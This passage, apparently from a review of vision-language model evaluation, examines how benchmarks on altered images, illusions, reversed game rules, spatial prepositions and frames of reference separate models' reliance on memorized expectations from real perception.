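Models might also give mirage-like answers when they do have an image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They compared each response with what the model wrote when the image was missing. They labeled the original response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said that it could not answer without the image. They left out the cases in between.

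A probe trained on such labels might learn only that some topics or phrasings go with mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. When one version of a question led to a mirage-like response and another did not, the two formed a pair with the same image and almost the same question but different labels. Linear probes trained on these pairs identified the label from the model's internal vectors with 75 percent accuracy for Ovis and 72 percent for Qwen on VQA-RAD, where chance is 50 percent. A simple classifier that read only the words of the responses reached 62 and 59 percent. On the other two benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes beat this classifier by only one to three points in some cases.

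Another probe received the difference between the model's internal vectors with and without the image, and its accuracy on VQA-RAD was 96 to 97 percent. This high accuracy is partly a result of the setup, because the labels come from comparing the same two runs of the model.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage, textual bias and spurious images. In textual bias, the question and its answer options are enough to suggest an answer, and the model relies on them. With a spurious image, the text is not enough, and the model forms internal states as if it had seen something that is not in the picture. Asked about pneumonia, for example, it might represent a cloudy lung and answer from that. Rewriting the questions could prevent textual bias but would not stop a model from forming spurious images.

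The proposal rests on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measure how much the text of a question Q helps a model with a Prior Harnessing Index, where $a^*$ is the correct answer and $Q_\emptyset$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI}(Q)=\log p(a^*\mid Q)-\log p(a^*\mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, this means the question typically made the correct answer 3.3 times as probable on MMMU-Pro but reduced its probability by about a third on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini also judged that a person would need the image for 98 percent of the mirage-like cases in VQA-RAD, compared with 58 percent in MMMU-Pro and 50 percent in MedXpertQA. The researchers suggest that mirages in VQA-RAD are mostly spurious images, while those in the other two benchmarks are a mix of both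 kinds, which would make them harder for a single probe to detect.

That is possible, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as subject and answer format. If a mixture made the probes less accurate, training them only on questions that seem to need an image should help, but it did not. Ben-Levi and colleagues reply that a model may answer questions from the text that a person could not. They call the existence of two kinds a hypothesis and say that testing it will require interventions on the model's internal states.

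A more basic problem is that the correct label can match the answer a model would guess without the image. If the cup is on the left, a model that answers "left" with and without the photograph may still have used the photograph when it was shown. Pictures that contradict the expected answer avoid this ambiguity, because a model that repeats the expected answer is then wrong.

### Counting in altered pictures

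*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can count correctly in altered pictures of familiar things. In one picture a puma has a fifth leg, and in another an Adidas-like logo has a fourth stripe. Other images show altered flags, chess positions, game boards and visual illusions, or grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

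The five main models were Gemini-2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They all answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17 percent on the test pictures. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5 and three smaller models trained to point at objects (Moondream-2B and two versions of Molmo).

| Test pictures | Five main models | GPT-5 | Three pointing models |
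|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 4.8% | 56.4% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.8% | 50.3% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% | 32.1% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 18.2% | 38.7% |
| Visual illusions | 50.9% | 48.5% | 53.4% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 18.2% | 6.2% |
| Average | 17.1% | 30.7% | 36.0% |

The average for the five main models, all from 2025, overstates their performance because the illusion questions have yes-or-no answers and half of those pictures are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11 percent. GPT-5 scored 31 percent, compared with 20 percent for o4-mini, largely because it did better on the chess pieces.

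About 76 percent of the five models' answers matched what Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. If the models had merely counted badly, their errors would have been more scattered. But the result doesn't show whether the models failed to see a puma's fifth leg or saw it and failed to report it. A model that can't see the legs clearly could reasonably answer "four" because pumas normally have four.

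Several experiments try to separate the influence of expectations from difficulty with counting. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17 to 38 percent, which suggests that familiar surroundings encourage the expected answer. Removing it may also have made counting easier by leaving less in the picture to confuse the model. Telling the models to answer only from what is visible in the image raised accuracy by only two points.

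In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) repeated four of the counting tasks with 14 models and a subtler change, turning each picture upside down. This makes an animal look less familiar but adds no detail. Alam also tried a prompt that asked for the number of "ITEMs" and defined each visible leg as one item. Together, the two changes raised accuracy on the animals from 3.6 to 22.2 percent and lowered the share of expected answers from 93.2 to 67.5 percent. Correct answers replaced most of the lost expected ones, so the models had been able to detect at least some of the extra legs they had not reported. The remaining 67.5 percent could be failures to detect the extra legs or failures to report them.

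Vo and colleagues tested the question more directly by training a linear probe to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the internal vectors of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose language backbone has half a billion parameters. The probe was right 95 percent of the time using the vision encoder's output and 89 percent using the backbone's last layer. The model's own answers were right 50 percent of the time, because it nearly always answered "four". They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides that information with what it has memorized.

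An image generator made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, so the probe may have detected traces of the editing instead of the legs. A control with plain, unedited rectangles partly addresses this concern. The probe distinguished four rectangles from five 99 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 66 percent. Rectangles have no usual number, so knowledge about animals can't explain this gap. The small model therefore has trouble turning what its encoder detects into a count, and expectations about animals make this worse.

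### Illusions that no longer deceive

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles are the same size, but people see the one surrounded by small circles as bigger than the one surrounded by large circles. A model can correctly answer that they are equal just by recognizing the illusion, because the solution is widely available online. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore altered 27 classic illusions so that the usual answer became wrong, for instance by making the two central circles different sizes.

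Their test, VI-Probe, also includes controls without the part that causes the illusion, here the surrounding circles. If a model sees the difference in the control but not in the altered illusion, its eyesight is good enough and the familiar pattern must be interfering. For each picture, the model has to answer both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly, which random answers would achieve 25 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues compare the drop in accuracy on the illusions with the drop on the controls:

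$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{illusion, original}}-A_{\text{illusion, altered}}|}{|A_{\text{control, original}}-A_{\text{control, altered}}|}$$

For GPT-5, the drops are 87.3 and 44.3 points, so R is 1.97. The table shows six of the 15 models.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
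| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 89.0% | 30.3% | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as memory overriding what the model sees, a value near 1 as the two competing, and a low value as the model seeing poorly or relying little on memory. They conclude that models repeat the usual answer for different reasons.

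The accuracies support this better than R does. A model that remembers the usual answer should do well on the original illusion and badly on the altered one. GPT-5 fits this description, since the illusion pattern lowers its accuracy by only 5 points on the original pictures but by 48 points on the altered ones. But GPT-5 gets 48 percent of the altered controls wrong, so about half of its errors on altered illusions might have occurred without the pattern. Qwen3-VL-235B misses 70 percent of the altered controls, and the pattern adds only 7 points to that. It seems to fail mainly because it can't detect the difference or tends to answer "the same".

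The pattern lowers Claude Opus 4.1's score by 21 points on the original pictures and 22 on the altered ones. Sun and colleagues interpret this as competition between memory and perception, but memory should not make a model worse at the original illusion. The surrounding shapes may instead make the comparison harder.

The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered pictures and fell by 84 points on the originals. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that GPT-5 can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. But a model that switched from always answering "the same" to always answering "different" would produce the same pattern without seeing the pictures any better. Improvement on both kinds of picture would be stronger evidence, and only three of the smaller Qwen models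 showed it.

### Familiar games with reversed rules

An extra leg or a slight difference in size may be hard to see, which complicates every test with altered pictures. Alam avoids this in VLM-Fix by keeping the picture the same and changing the rule for who wins a game, so a model that can read the board under one rule can also read it under the other. The test uses 300 final positions from each of four games: tic-tac-toe, Reversi, Connect Four, and Dots and Boxes. The prompt states either the usual rule or its reverse, such as that three in a row loses, and asks which player won or lost.

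The 14 models averaged 67.1 percent under the usual rules and 52.5 percent under the reversed ones, where guessing would give 50. Every model did worse under the reversed rules except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved from 66.8 to 71.7 percent. GPT-5.2 scored highest under both, with 88.0 and 76.4 percent. On Reversi, Molmo2-4B fell from 65.1 to 22.2 percent, far below chance, so it must often have applied the usual rule even though the prompt stated the opposite.

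Alam then varied the prompt to find the source of the errors:

| Version of the task | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the winner or loser | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Replaces "winner" and "loser" with invented words | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| Uses the invented words but defines them as a favorable or unfavorable outcome | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| Asks directly about the board, such as who has fewer pieces | 71.0% | 68.8% |
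| Gives the board as text, without an image | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Asks for the winner or loser after written reasoning | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Uses the invented words after written reasoning | 84.8% | 84.1% |

On the direct questions, which measure how well the models read the board, accuracy was only about 70 percent, so misreading the board accounts for many of the errors even under the usual rules. With reversed rules, accuracy dropped another 16 points below that level, and this loss can't come from the picture. It nearly disappeared when invented words replaced "winner" and "loser", and returned when the prompt said which invented word was favorable. A similar loss occurred when the board was plain text. The models' habits with the words "win" and "lose" therefore explain the loss better than anything about vision does.

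Training can strengthen such habits. When Alam trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on one version of the rules, the models improved on new examples of that version but fell below their original accuracy on the other version. Training them on both versions of two games improved their results on the other two games.

Alam also tried to correct the errors inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B by moving the internal vector at one of the last 12 layers toward a vector from an example with a matching rule and answer. Accuracy rose, most clearly for Reversi and for Dots and Boxes, and Alam concludes that some of the errors arise late in the network and can be edited there. But a separate classifier first had to predict the rule and answer to select the matching example, so the edit may have supplied the model with the classifier's answer.

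## Tests of spatial words with matched pairs of images and captions

In the tests with five-legged pumas and reversed game rules, the expected answer was wrong. Researchers can also design tests where knowing what is usual, such as that mugs usually stand on tables, doesn't help. They photograph the same objects in several arrangements and offer the model one caption for each arrangement, so every caption is right for one photograph and wrong for the others. A model that uses the picture should change its choice of caption when the arrangement changes.

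### One mug and four captions

*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduces What's Up, a test built from 820 photographs of household objects. The researchers put the camera on a tripod, kept the background nearly empty and moved only the objects. One set of four photographs shows a mug on a table, under it, to its left and to its right. For each photograph, the model scores four captions that differ only in the preposition: "on", "under", "left of" or "right of".

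Suppose a contrastive model gives the four captions similarities of 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28 for the first photograph (the numbers are invented). It correctly chooses "on". If it largely ignores prepositions, the similarities will hardly change for the other three photographs, and it will wrongly choose "on" each time. Its accuracy is then 25 percent, the same as random guessing.

Two stricter scores show whether a model favors one answer regardless of the photograph. Pair accuracy gives credit only if the model is right about both photographs in a pair with opposite relations, such as "on" and "under". Set accuracy gives credit only if it is right about all four photographs in a set. A model that always answers "on" gets zero on both scores. Random guessing gets about 6 percent of the pairs and 0.4 percent of the sets right.

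### Two earlier tests and their flaws

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 items, each with two images and a caption for each image. The two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The model scores how well each caption matches each image. An item counts toward the text score if the right caption scores higher for both images, and toward the image score if the right image scores higher for both captions. The group score requires both, so the two correct pairings must score higher than the two wrong ones. Chance is one in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four scores put the correct pairings on top.

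| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

None of the 19 models beat chance on the image score or the group score. Results this far below chance suggest fixed preferences. A model that scores the same image higher for both captions always fails the image score on that item, while a model that guessed would sometimes pass.

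Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that some items are hard for reasons unrelated to how words combine. One item requires knowing that lizards are cold-blooded and polar bears are not, and another requires reading the French words for "hot" and "cold". In 38 items, an important detail is small, blurry or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's group score on these was zero. Diwan and colleagues consider only 171 of the 400 items a direct test of combining words. The overall score is therefore hard to interpret, but the other items don't fully explain the models' poor results. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only where the shared words did not keep the same meaning in both captions, for instance because one caption contained an idiom.

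In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a much larger benchmark, ARO, with nearly 24,000 questions about relations. Given a photograph, the model chooses between two captions such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". On spatial relations, CLIP was right 56 percent of the time, and BLIP, a model trained partly to write captions, was right 66 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent.

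ARO has no second photograph in which the tree is behind the dog, so a model can sometimes reject the wrong caption without using the image. For example, no photograph would match "The grass is eating the horse." Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested two text-only models on ARO and two similar benchmarks. One model rated how plausible a caption was, and the other checked its grammar. On 9 of the 10 tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

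This flaw casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. A model that scores near chance has failed even though the text often revealed the correct answer. BLIP, for example, gave a probability of 81 percent to the caption in which the grass eats the horse. But when a new training method raises a model's score on ARO, the model may only have learned to recognize odd sentences.

To fix the flaw, Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write wrong captions that were fluent and plausible. People then removed any that fit the image. Finally, the researchers selected items so that the wrong caption was the more plausible one as often as the right caption. On the resulting 7,512 items, training on rearranged captions helped much less than it had seemed to on the older benchmarks, and the 17 CLIP models still had trouble with how words combine.

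Each caption in What's Up is correct for one of the photographs, so the dataset doesn't need such a repair. Kamath and colleagues tested 18 models on What's Up and on COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, two sets of everyday photographs with two captions per photograph. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | What's Up | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
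| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 31.0% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 26.1% | 49.5% | 47.3% |
| NegCLIP, trained on rearranged captions | 34.4% | 46.9% | 46.0% |
| BLIP (14M) | 38.5% | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| BLIP, also trained to answer questions | 47.8% | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| XVLM, also trained on COCO | 42.1% | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.0% |

The CLIP models have trouble with the spatial relations, not with the objects or the photographs. When Kamath and colleagues recolored the objects and offered four captions that differed only in the color named, four CLIP-type models chose the correct caption every time.

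They also checked whether these models represent a relation in the same way for different objects. They took the vector for the mug on the table, subtracted the one for the mug under the table and added the one for a bowl under the table. If "on" differs from "under" in the same way for both objects, the resulting vector should be closest to the photograph of the bowl on the table. This happened in 9 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent in the equivalent test with colors. With four candidates, chance would be 25 percent. The rate is probably below chance because the first two vectors are so similar that they nearly cancel out, leaving the sum closest to the bowl under the table.

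### Captions that seldom need a spatial word

To find out why models do poorly on spatial prepositions, Kamath and colleagues examined LAION-2B, a collection of web images and captions used to train some versions of CLIP. Common spatial prepositions appeared in only 0.2 percent of the captions, and they were often uninformative. A reader can guess that a house is "above" the water without seeing the picture, and "left" may mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the photograph. Even good examples may teach a contrastive model little, since it can usually match captions to images by the nouns alone.

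If rarity is the problem, a more common expression for the same relation should work better. The word "background" alone appears in 0.84 percent of the captions. Two CLIP models trained on LAION were given photographs of one object behind another and had to choose between two captions, so chance was 50 percent. They chose correctly 52 percent of the time when the captions used "behind" and 67 percent of the time when the captions had the form "a cup with a plate in the background". The models had evidently learned something about depth but had not connected it with "behind".

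More examples did not solve the problem, however. Further training on 300,000 examples, including spatial captions for COCO and GQA photographs, raised CLIP's accuracy on those two tests by an average of 14.6 points, but its accuracy on What's Up fell from 31.0 to 26.7 percent. Training on four million LAION captions with prepositions raised it only to 33.1 percent. Kamath and colleagues then added a copy of each caption with the opposite preposition, but the model could not learn to tell the two apart even on its training data. Ambiguous captions may be part of the reason, since a model cannot learn a consistent rule for "left" from captions that follow different conventions. The failure also raises the question of whether CLIP's design is suited to the task.

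### Whether one vector can hold a whole scene

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that a model that scores matches by the cosine similarity of two vectors, as CLIP does, cannot represent objects, attributes, spatial relations and negation together, however well it is trained.

They make their case in a simplified world. Each object has one typical image and one name, no object is a kind of another, and there are no more objects than the vectors have dimensions. The encoders are perfect, in the sense that they put every image and text in the best available place. If the task is impossible even here, Kang and colleagues reason, it must be impossible in the real world. They set four conditions:

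1. A picture is closer to the names of the objects in it than to other names, and pictures of the same object are closer to each other than to pictures of something else.
2. A red cup with a blue plate has a different vector from a blue cup with a red plate.
3. Pictures with different spatial relations have different vectors, and pictures that share a relation are closer together.
4. "Not a cup" is far from pictures of cups, and two negated names are closer to each other than the plain names are.

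The proof starts with a picture of two objects, x and y. Its vector should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from all others. If the objects' vectors are spread evenly, the best choice is their sum, scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{i}(x,y)=\frac{\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)}{\lVert\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\rVert}$$

An attribute should change an object's vector only slightly, because a red cup is still a cup. Kang and colleagues therefore add a small amount of the vector for the attribute a:

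$$\mathbf{i}(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(x)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)$$

Here δ is a small number, and p keeps the length at 1. A red cup with a blue plate is then the sum of "cup", "plate", a little "red" and a little "blue". A blue cup with a red plate has the same sum, so the second condition fails.

The argument about relations uses three pictures. The first has its objects in the same part of the frame as the second and in the same relation to each other as the third, so its vector should be similar to both of theirs. But the best vectors for the second and third pictures differ from the sum of the object vectors in exactly opposite directions, so moving the first picture's vector toward one moves it away from the other. Negation fails because the vector for "not a chair" ends up directly opposite the one for "chair". That puts it closer to "penguin" than to "not a penguin", although many pictures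 show neither a chair nor a penguin.

The proof does not show that the task is impossible, because it considers only the vector that is best for recognizing objects. The conditions require only that some similarities be greater than others, and many vectors satisfy them. Let u be the unit vector for a cup with a plate, and w a unit vector at right angles to all the object vectors. Suppose the picture and caption with the cup on the left both have the vector √0.99 u + 0.1 w, and those with the cup on the right have √0.99 u − 0.1 w. Each picture then has a similarity of 1 with the right caption and 0.98 with the wrong one, and the objects still dominate both vectors. A model might not have enough capacity to do this for every combination of objects, but a proof of that would have to quantify the capacity.

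The argument is more convincing as an account of what training tends to produce. If the loss mostly rewards recognizing objects, adding up their vectors is an easy solution, but it discards where each object is. Even then, the real vectors are less orderly than the argument requires. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) describes them as unevenly spread, with images and texts in separate regions.

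Kang and colleagues trained CLIP further on artificial pictures of objects in different positions, and it then scored 25.5 percent on What's Up. They next kept the vectors for all the image patches and words, which CLIP normally discards after computing its final two vectors. They trained a small network to score captions from the similarity of every word with every patch. It scored 62.6 percent when trained on the artificial pictures and 63.7 percent when trained on COCO photographs.

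The improvement suggests that the patches contain spatial information that CLIP's usual score doesn't use. It doesn't show that the single vector lacks this information, since a different type of small network scored only 29.4 percent with the same table. The successful network also benefited from fixed patterns that the researchers used in place of the rows for words such as "left". Without these patterns, it scored 48.6 percent.

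The training data and the model design probably both contribute to these failures. If a single vector could not represent such relations at all, the better result with "background" would be hard to explain. Rarity alone does not easily explain why models fail to learn from opposite captions. Pyo and Chiang, in *Where's the Chicken?*, likewise attribute the problem to the architecture and the training objective rather than to data alone.

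### From 25 to 96 percent

The geometric argument doesn't apply to generative models, whose backbone reads all the visual tokens along with the words. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same group limits its claim to models with two separate encoders and notes that generative models can answer simple spatial questions.

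Some models match spatial words to photographs very accurately. In August 2026, Xiwei Liu and colleagues tested three models on 614 photographs from What's Up, after removing those whose right answer was "on" or "under". With four options per question, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.8 percent, LLaVA-1.5-13B 40.2 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 96.1 percent. Qwen made about 24 errors, so it answered every question correctly in at least 88 percent of the 205 sets of photographs, even if each error fell in a different set. A fixed preference for one preposition could not produce this result.

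All three models have the same basic design, so a generative backbone is evidently not enough. LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from CLIP, while Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, a two-dimensional position encoding and far more training on images. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters. The photographs have also been public since 2023, so Qwen may have seen some of them in training.

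### Descriptions with several relations

Photographs of two objects on an empty table are an easy case, since real descriptions often combine several relations to pick out one object among many, such as a baseball player who stands left of a helmet and right of home plate. In *Exploring Spatial Language Grounding Through Referring Expressions*, Tumu and Kordjamshidi (2025) gave three models such descriptions and asked for a box around the right object. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box (IoU) was above 0.5.

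| Spatial relations in the description | LLaVA | Grounding DINO | MGA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 73.9% | 62.4% |
| Two, one after the other | 30.8% | 70.7% | 63.2% |
| Two, joined by "and" | 31.6% | 68.5% | 63.0% |
| Three | 30.2% | 67.8% | 65.2% |

LLaVA and Grounding DINO, a general object detector that accepts text, did worse as descriptions included more relations, but MGA-Net, an older model that splits a description into parts and compares the positions of boxes, did not. All three had trouble with negated relations such as "not to the left of the man".

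These scores overstate how much the models use the relations. A fourth model, OWL-ViT, received only the name of the object, such as "player", and still found the right one 56.3 percent of the time. Grounding DINO, which received the full description, scored 70.9 percent overall, less than 15 points higher. LLaVA's overall score of 35.0 percent may instead understate how much it understood, because the model had little training in drawing boxes.

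*MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 4,500 questions about everyday photographs. A one-step question is about a single position or relation. A three-step question combines an attribute, a position and a relation, for example by asking for the farthest round object on one side of a room. The model chooses from four options and draws a box around the object. Half of the questions require a change of viewpoint, and the table omits these.

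| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Three steps, with a correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 88.4% | 81.2% | 71.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 79.6% | 70.1% | 57.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 76.4% | 63.6% | 55.7% | 10.4% |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.4% | 60.4% | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Thinking) | 66.5% | 60.0% | 49.7% | 4.7% |

The strongest of these models came out in late 2025, so the scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. Still, success on What's Up doesn't carry over fully to ordinary photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a newer and slightly larger relative of the model that scored 96.1 percent on that test, got 72.8 percent of the one-step questions right.

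Accuracy falls with each added step, but no more than expected if errors accumulate across steps. If Gemini-3-Pro had an 88.4 percent chance of getting each of three steps right, it would get all three right 69 percent of the time, close to its actual 71.1 percent. This is only a rough check because the steps are not equally hard. It suggests that the models have no special difficulty combining relations, and that longer questions mainly give them more chances to make their ordinary errors.

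On average, 59 percent of the models' correct answers had a wrong box, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a shortcut that involves no real spatial understanding. But a model may know roughly where an object is and be bad at writing coordinates. Molmo2-8B's near-zero box scores are hard to explain otherwise, since it belongs to a family of models trained to point at objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also kept nearly all its accuracy on relations when Xiwei Liu and colleagues removed the information it needed to draw a box. Requiring a box therefore tests an additional skill, which a robot needs to pick up the right cup, and a model can fail this test without having guessed the answer.

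It is also unclear why some models draw better boxes than others. With reasoning before the answer, InternVL-3.5's score with a correct box rose from 5.2 percent at 8 billion parameters to 27.4 percent at 38 billion, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a larger vision encoder. Without reasoning, the same two models scored 9.4 and 9.7 percent, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation.

Training on 6,791 similar examples raised Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct's score on the test from 37.8 to 62.9 percent across all the questions, and from 31.0 to 53.8 percent when the box also had to be correct. Its scores on five other spatial benchmarks rose by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. As with CLIP in 2023, most of what the model learned was specific to the kind of question it was trained on.

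## Tests of frames of reference and of other viewpoints

Each caption in What's Up has one right answer because "left" always means the left side of the picture. But in conversation, someone sitting across the table who asks for the cup on the left may mean their own left or the listener's. A model can locate both cups correctly and still choose the wrong one because it misidentifies whose left the speaker meant.

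### One scene in several frames

A frame of reference is the viewpoint and the axes that fix the meaning of words such as "left" and "behind". The linguist Stephen Levinson distinguished three kinds. An absolute frame uses fixed directions such as north and south. An intrinsic frame uses the sides of the object itself, so "in front of the car" means near its headlights. A relative frame uses the position of an observer, who may be the speaker or the listener. Most languages have several frames, but Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, has only the absolute one, according to Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*

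A relative frame takes an extra step. A ball has no front, so an observer who describes something as "in front of the ball" has to give the ball a front first. Languages do this in three ways:

- The translated version gives the object the observer's own axes. The observer looks toward the far side of the object, so the far side becomes its front. Hausa speakers prefer this version.
- The rotated version turns the axes by 180 degrees, as if the object were a person facing the observer. The near side becomes the front, and left and right change places. Tamil speakers prefer this version.
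- The reflected version makes the near side the front but leaves left and right as the observer sees them. English speakers prefer this version.

Suppose a map has x running east and y running north. A car stands at (0, 0) and faces east. A camera at (0, −5) looks north at it, and a listener at (5, 0) looks west at it. One ball lies at (0, 2) and another at (2, 0).

| Frame | Ball at (0, 2) | Ball at (2, 0) |
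|---|---|---|
| Absolute | north of the car | east of the car |
| Intrinsic, from the car | left of the car | in front of the car |
| Relative, from the listener, reflected | right of the car | in front of the car |
| Relative, from the camera, reflected | behind the car | right of the car |
| Relative, from the camera, rotated | behind the car | left of the car |
| Relative, from the camera, translated | in front of the car | right of the car |

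An English speaker could correctly describe the first ball as behind the car, to its left, or to its right. This ball is "behind the car" in both the rotated and the reflected version. To tell which version someone uses, we need the second ball, which is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

### How COMFORT measures a model's frame

To find out which frame a model uses, Lee and colleagues built a test called COMFORT from computer-generated pictures. A ball moves around a central object in 10-degree steps, giving 36 positions. In one part of the test, the central object is another ball. In the other, it is one of ten things with a clear front, such as a car, a horse or a chair, and a woman stands nearby as a possible listener. The questions have the form "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" and either leave the viewpoint open or begin with a phrase such as "From the woman's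 viewpoint".

The simplest score is accuracy. "Yes" counts as correct if the ball is less than 90 degrees from the exact direction, and "no" does otherwise. Seventeen of the 36 positions are within that range, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 47.2 percent.

Accuracy treats a ball that is exactly to the left like one that is barely to the left. A finer measure uses the probability of "yes" and compares it with a smooth curve. If θ is the angle between the ball and the exact direction, the reference value is

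$$\lambda(\theta)=\frac{\cos\theta+1}{2}$$

This is 1 for a ball exactly to the left, 0.75 at 60 degrees, 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0 on the opposite side. Many models favor "yes", so the researchers first rescale each model's probabilities to run from 0 to 1. With $\hat p_i$ as the rescaled probability for picture i, the error over n pictures is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat p_i-\lambda(\theta_i)\big)^2}$$

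Lee and colleagues compute the error separately for each frame of reference and multiply it by 100. On this scale, random answers give an error of 46.3. The model seems to use the frame with the lowest error.

Because the probabilities are rescaled, a model can have a low error even if it answers poorly. The error measures whether the model's probabilities follow the ball around the circle. If a model's probability of "yes" varies only between 0.90 and 0.95, it answers "yes" every time, but rescaling stretches this variation over the whole range. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the lowest error of all nine models on the objects with fronts (18.4), although its accuracy was only 55.2 percent.

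Two further measures check whether a model is consistent. Symmetric consistency compares positions at the same angle on either side of the exact direction, which should get the same probability. Opposite consistency checks that the probabilities of "left" and "right" for the same picture add up to 1:

$$c_{\text{opp}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat p_i^{\,\text{left}}+\hat p_i^{\,\text{right}}-1\big)^2}$$

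If a model gives 0.9 to "left" and 0.3 to "right", it is off by 0.2 for that picture. "In front" and "behind" form the other pair of opposites.

### A preference for the camera's view

Six of the nine models (GPT-4o, two versions of LLaVA-1.5, InternLM-XComposer2, MiniCPM-V and GLaMM) preferred the camera's view with the reflected axes used in English. The other three, all from the BLIP family, had no clear preference and often misreported which objects were in the picture.

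When no viewpoint was specified, GPT-4o favoured the camera's frame, with an error of 35.1, compared with 50.9 for the object's frame and 51.3 for the listener's. This preference came almost entirely from "left" and "right". For "behind", the error was 38.3 in the camera's frame and 36.7 in each of the other two. Depth is harder to read from a flat picture than horizontal position, and experiments on LLaVA's internals suggest that the model partly confuses depth with height.

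Lee and colleagues then told the models which viewpoint to take. GPT-4o answered 78.3 percent of the questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint, but only about 53 percent from the object's and 49 percent from the listener's. All the other models also scored close to 50 percent from these two viewpoints.

A score of about 50 percent could come from guessing, or from a model that ignored the instruction and used the camera's view perfectly. The object faces left or right in the picture, so its own left is at right angles to the camera's left. The two frames give the same answer for 18 of the 36 positions. A model that used the camera's view perfectly would have an error of 50 in the object's frame. GPT-4o's error fell from 50.9 to about 45 when the question named the object's viewpoint, so the instruction had a small effect.

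The consistency results are harder to interpret because the published numbers, as labelled, contradict the text. Lee and colleagues write that GPT-4o did not do significantly better than random on opposite consistency, but its listed scores are 14.2 for the balls and 16.7 for the other objects, compared with 44.2 for random answers (lower is better). Some columns may have the wrong labels. The noise column, which measures how jagged a model's probability curve is, lists 43.1 and 38.8 for GPT-4o. These values would fit the written claim, and they are suspiciously high for noise in a curve whose error was only about 28.

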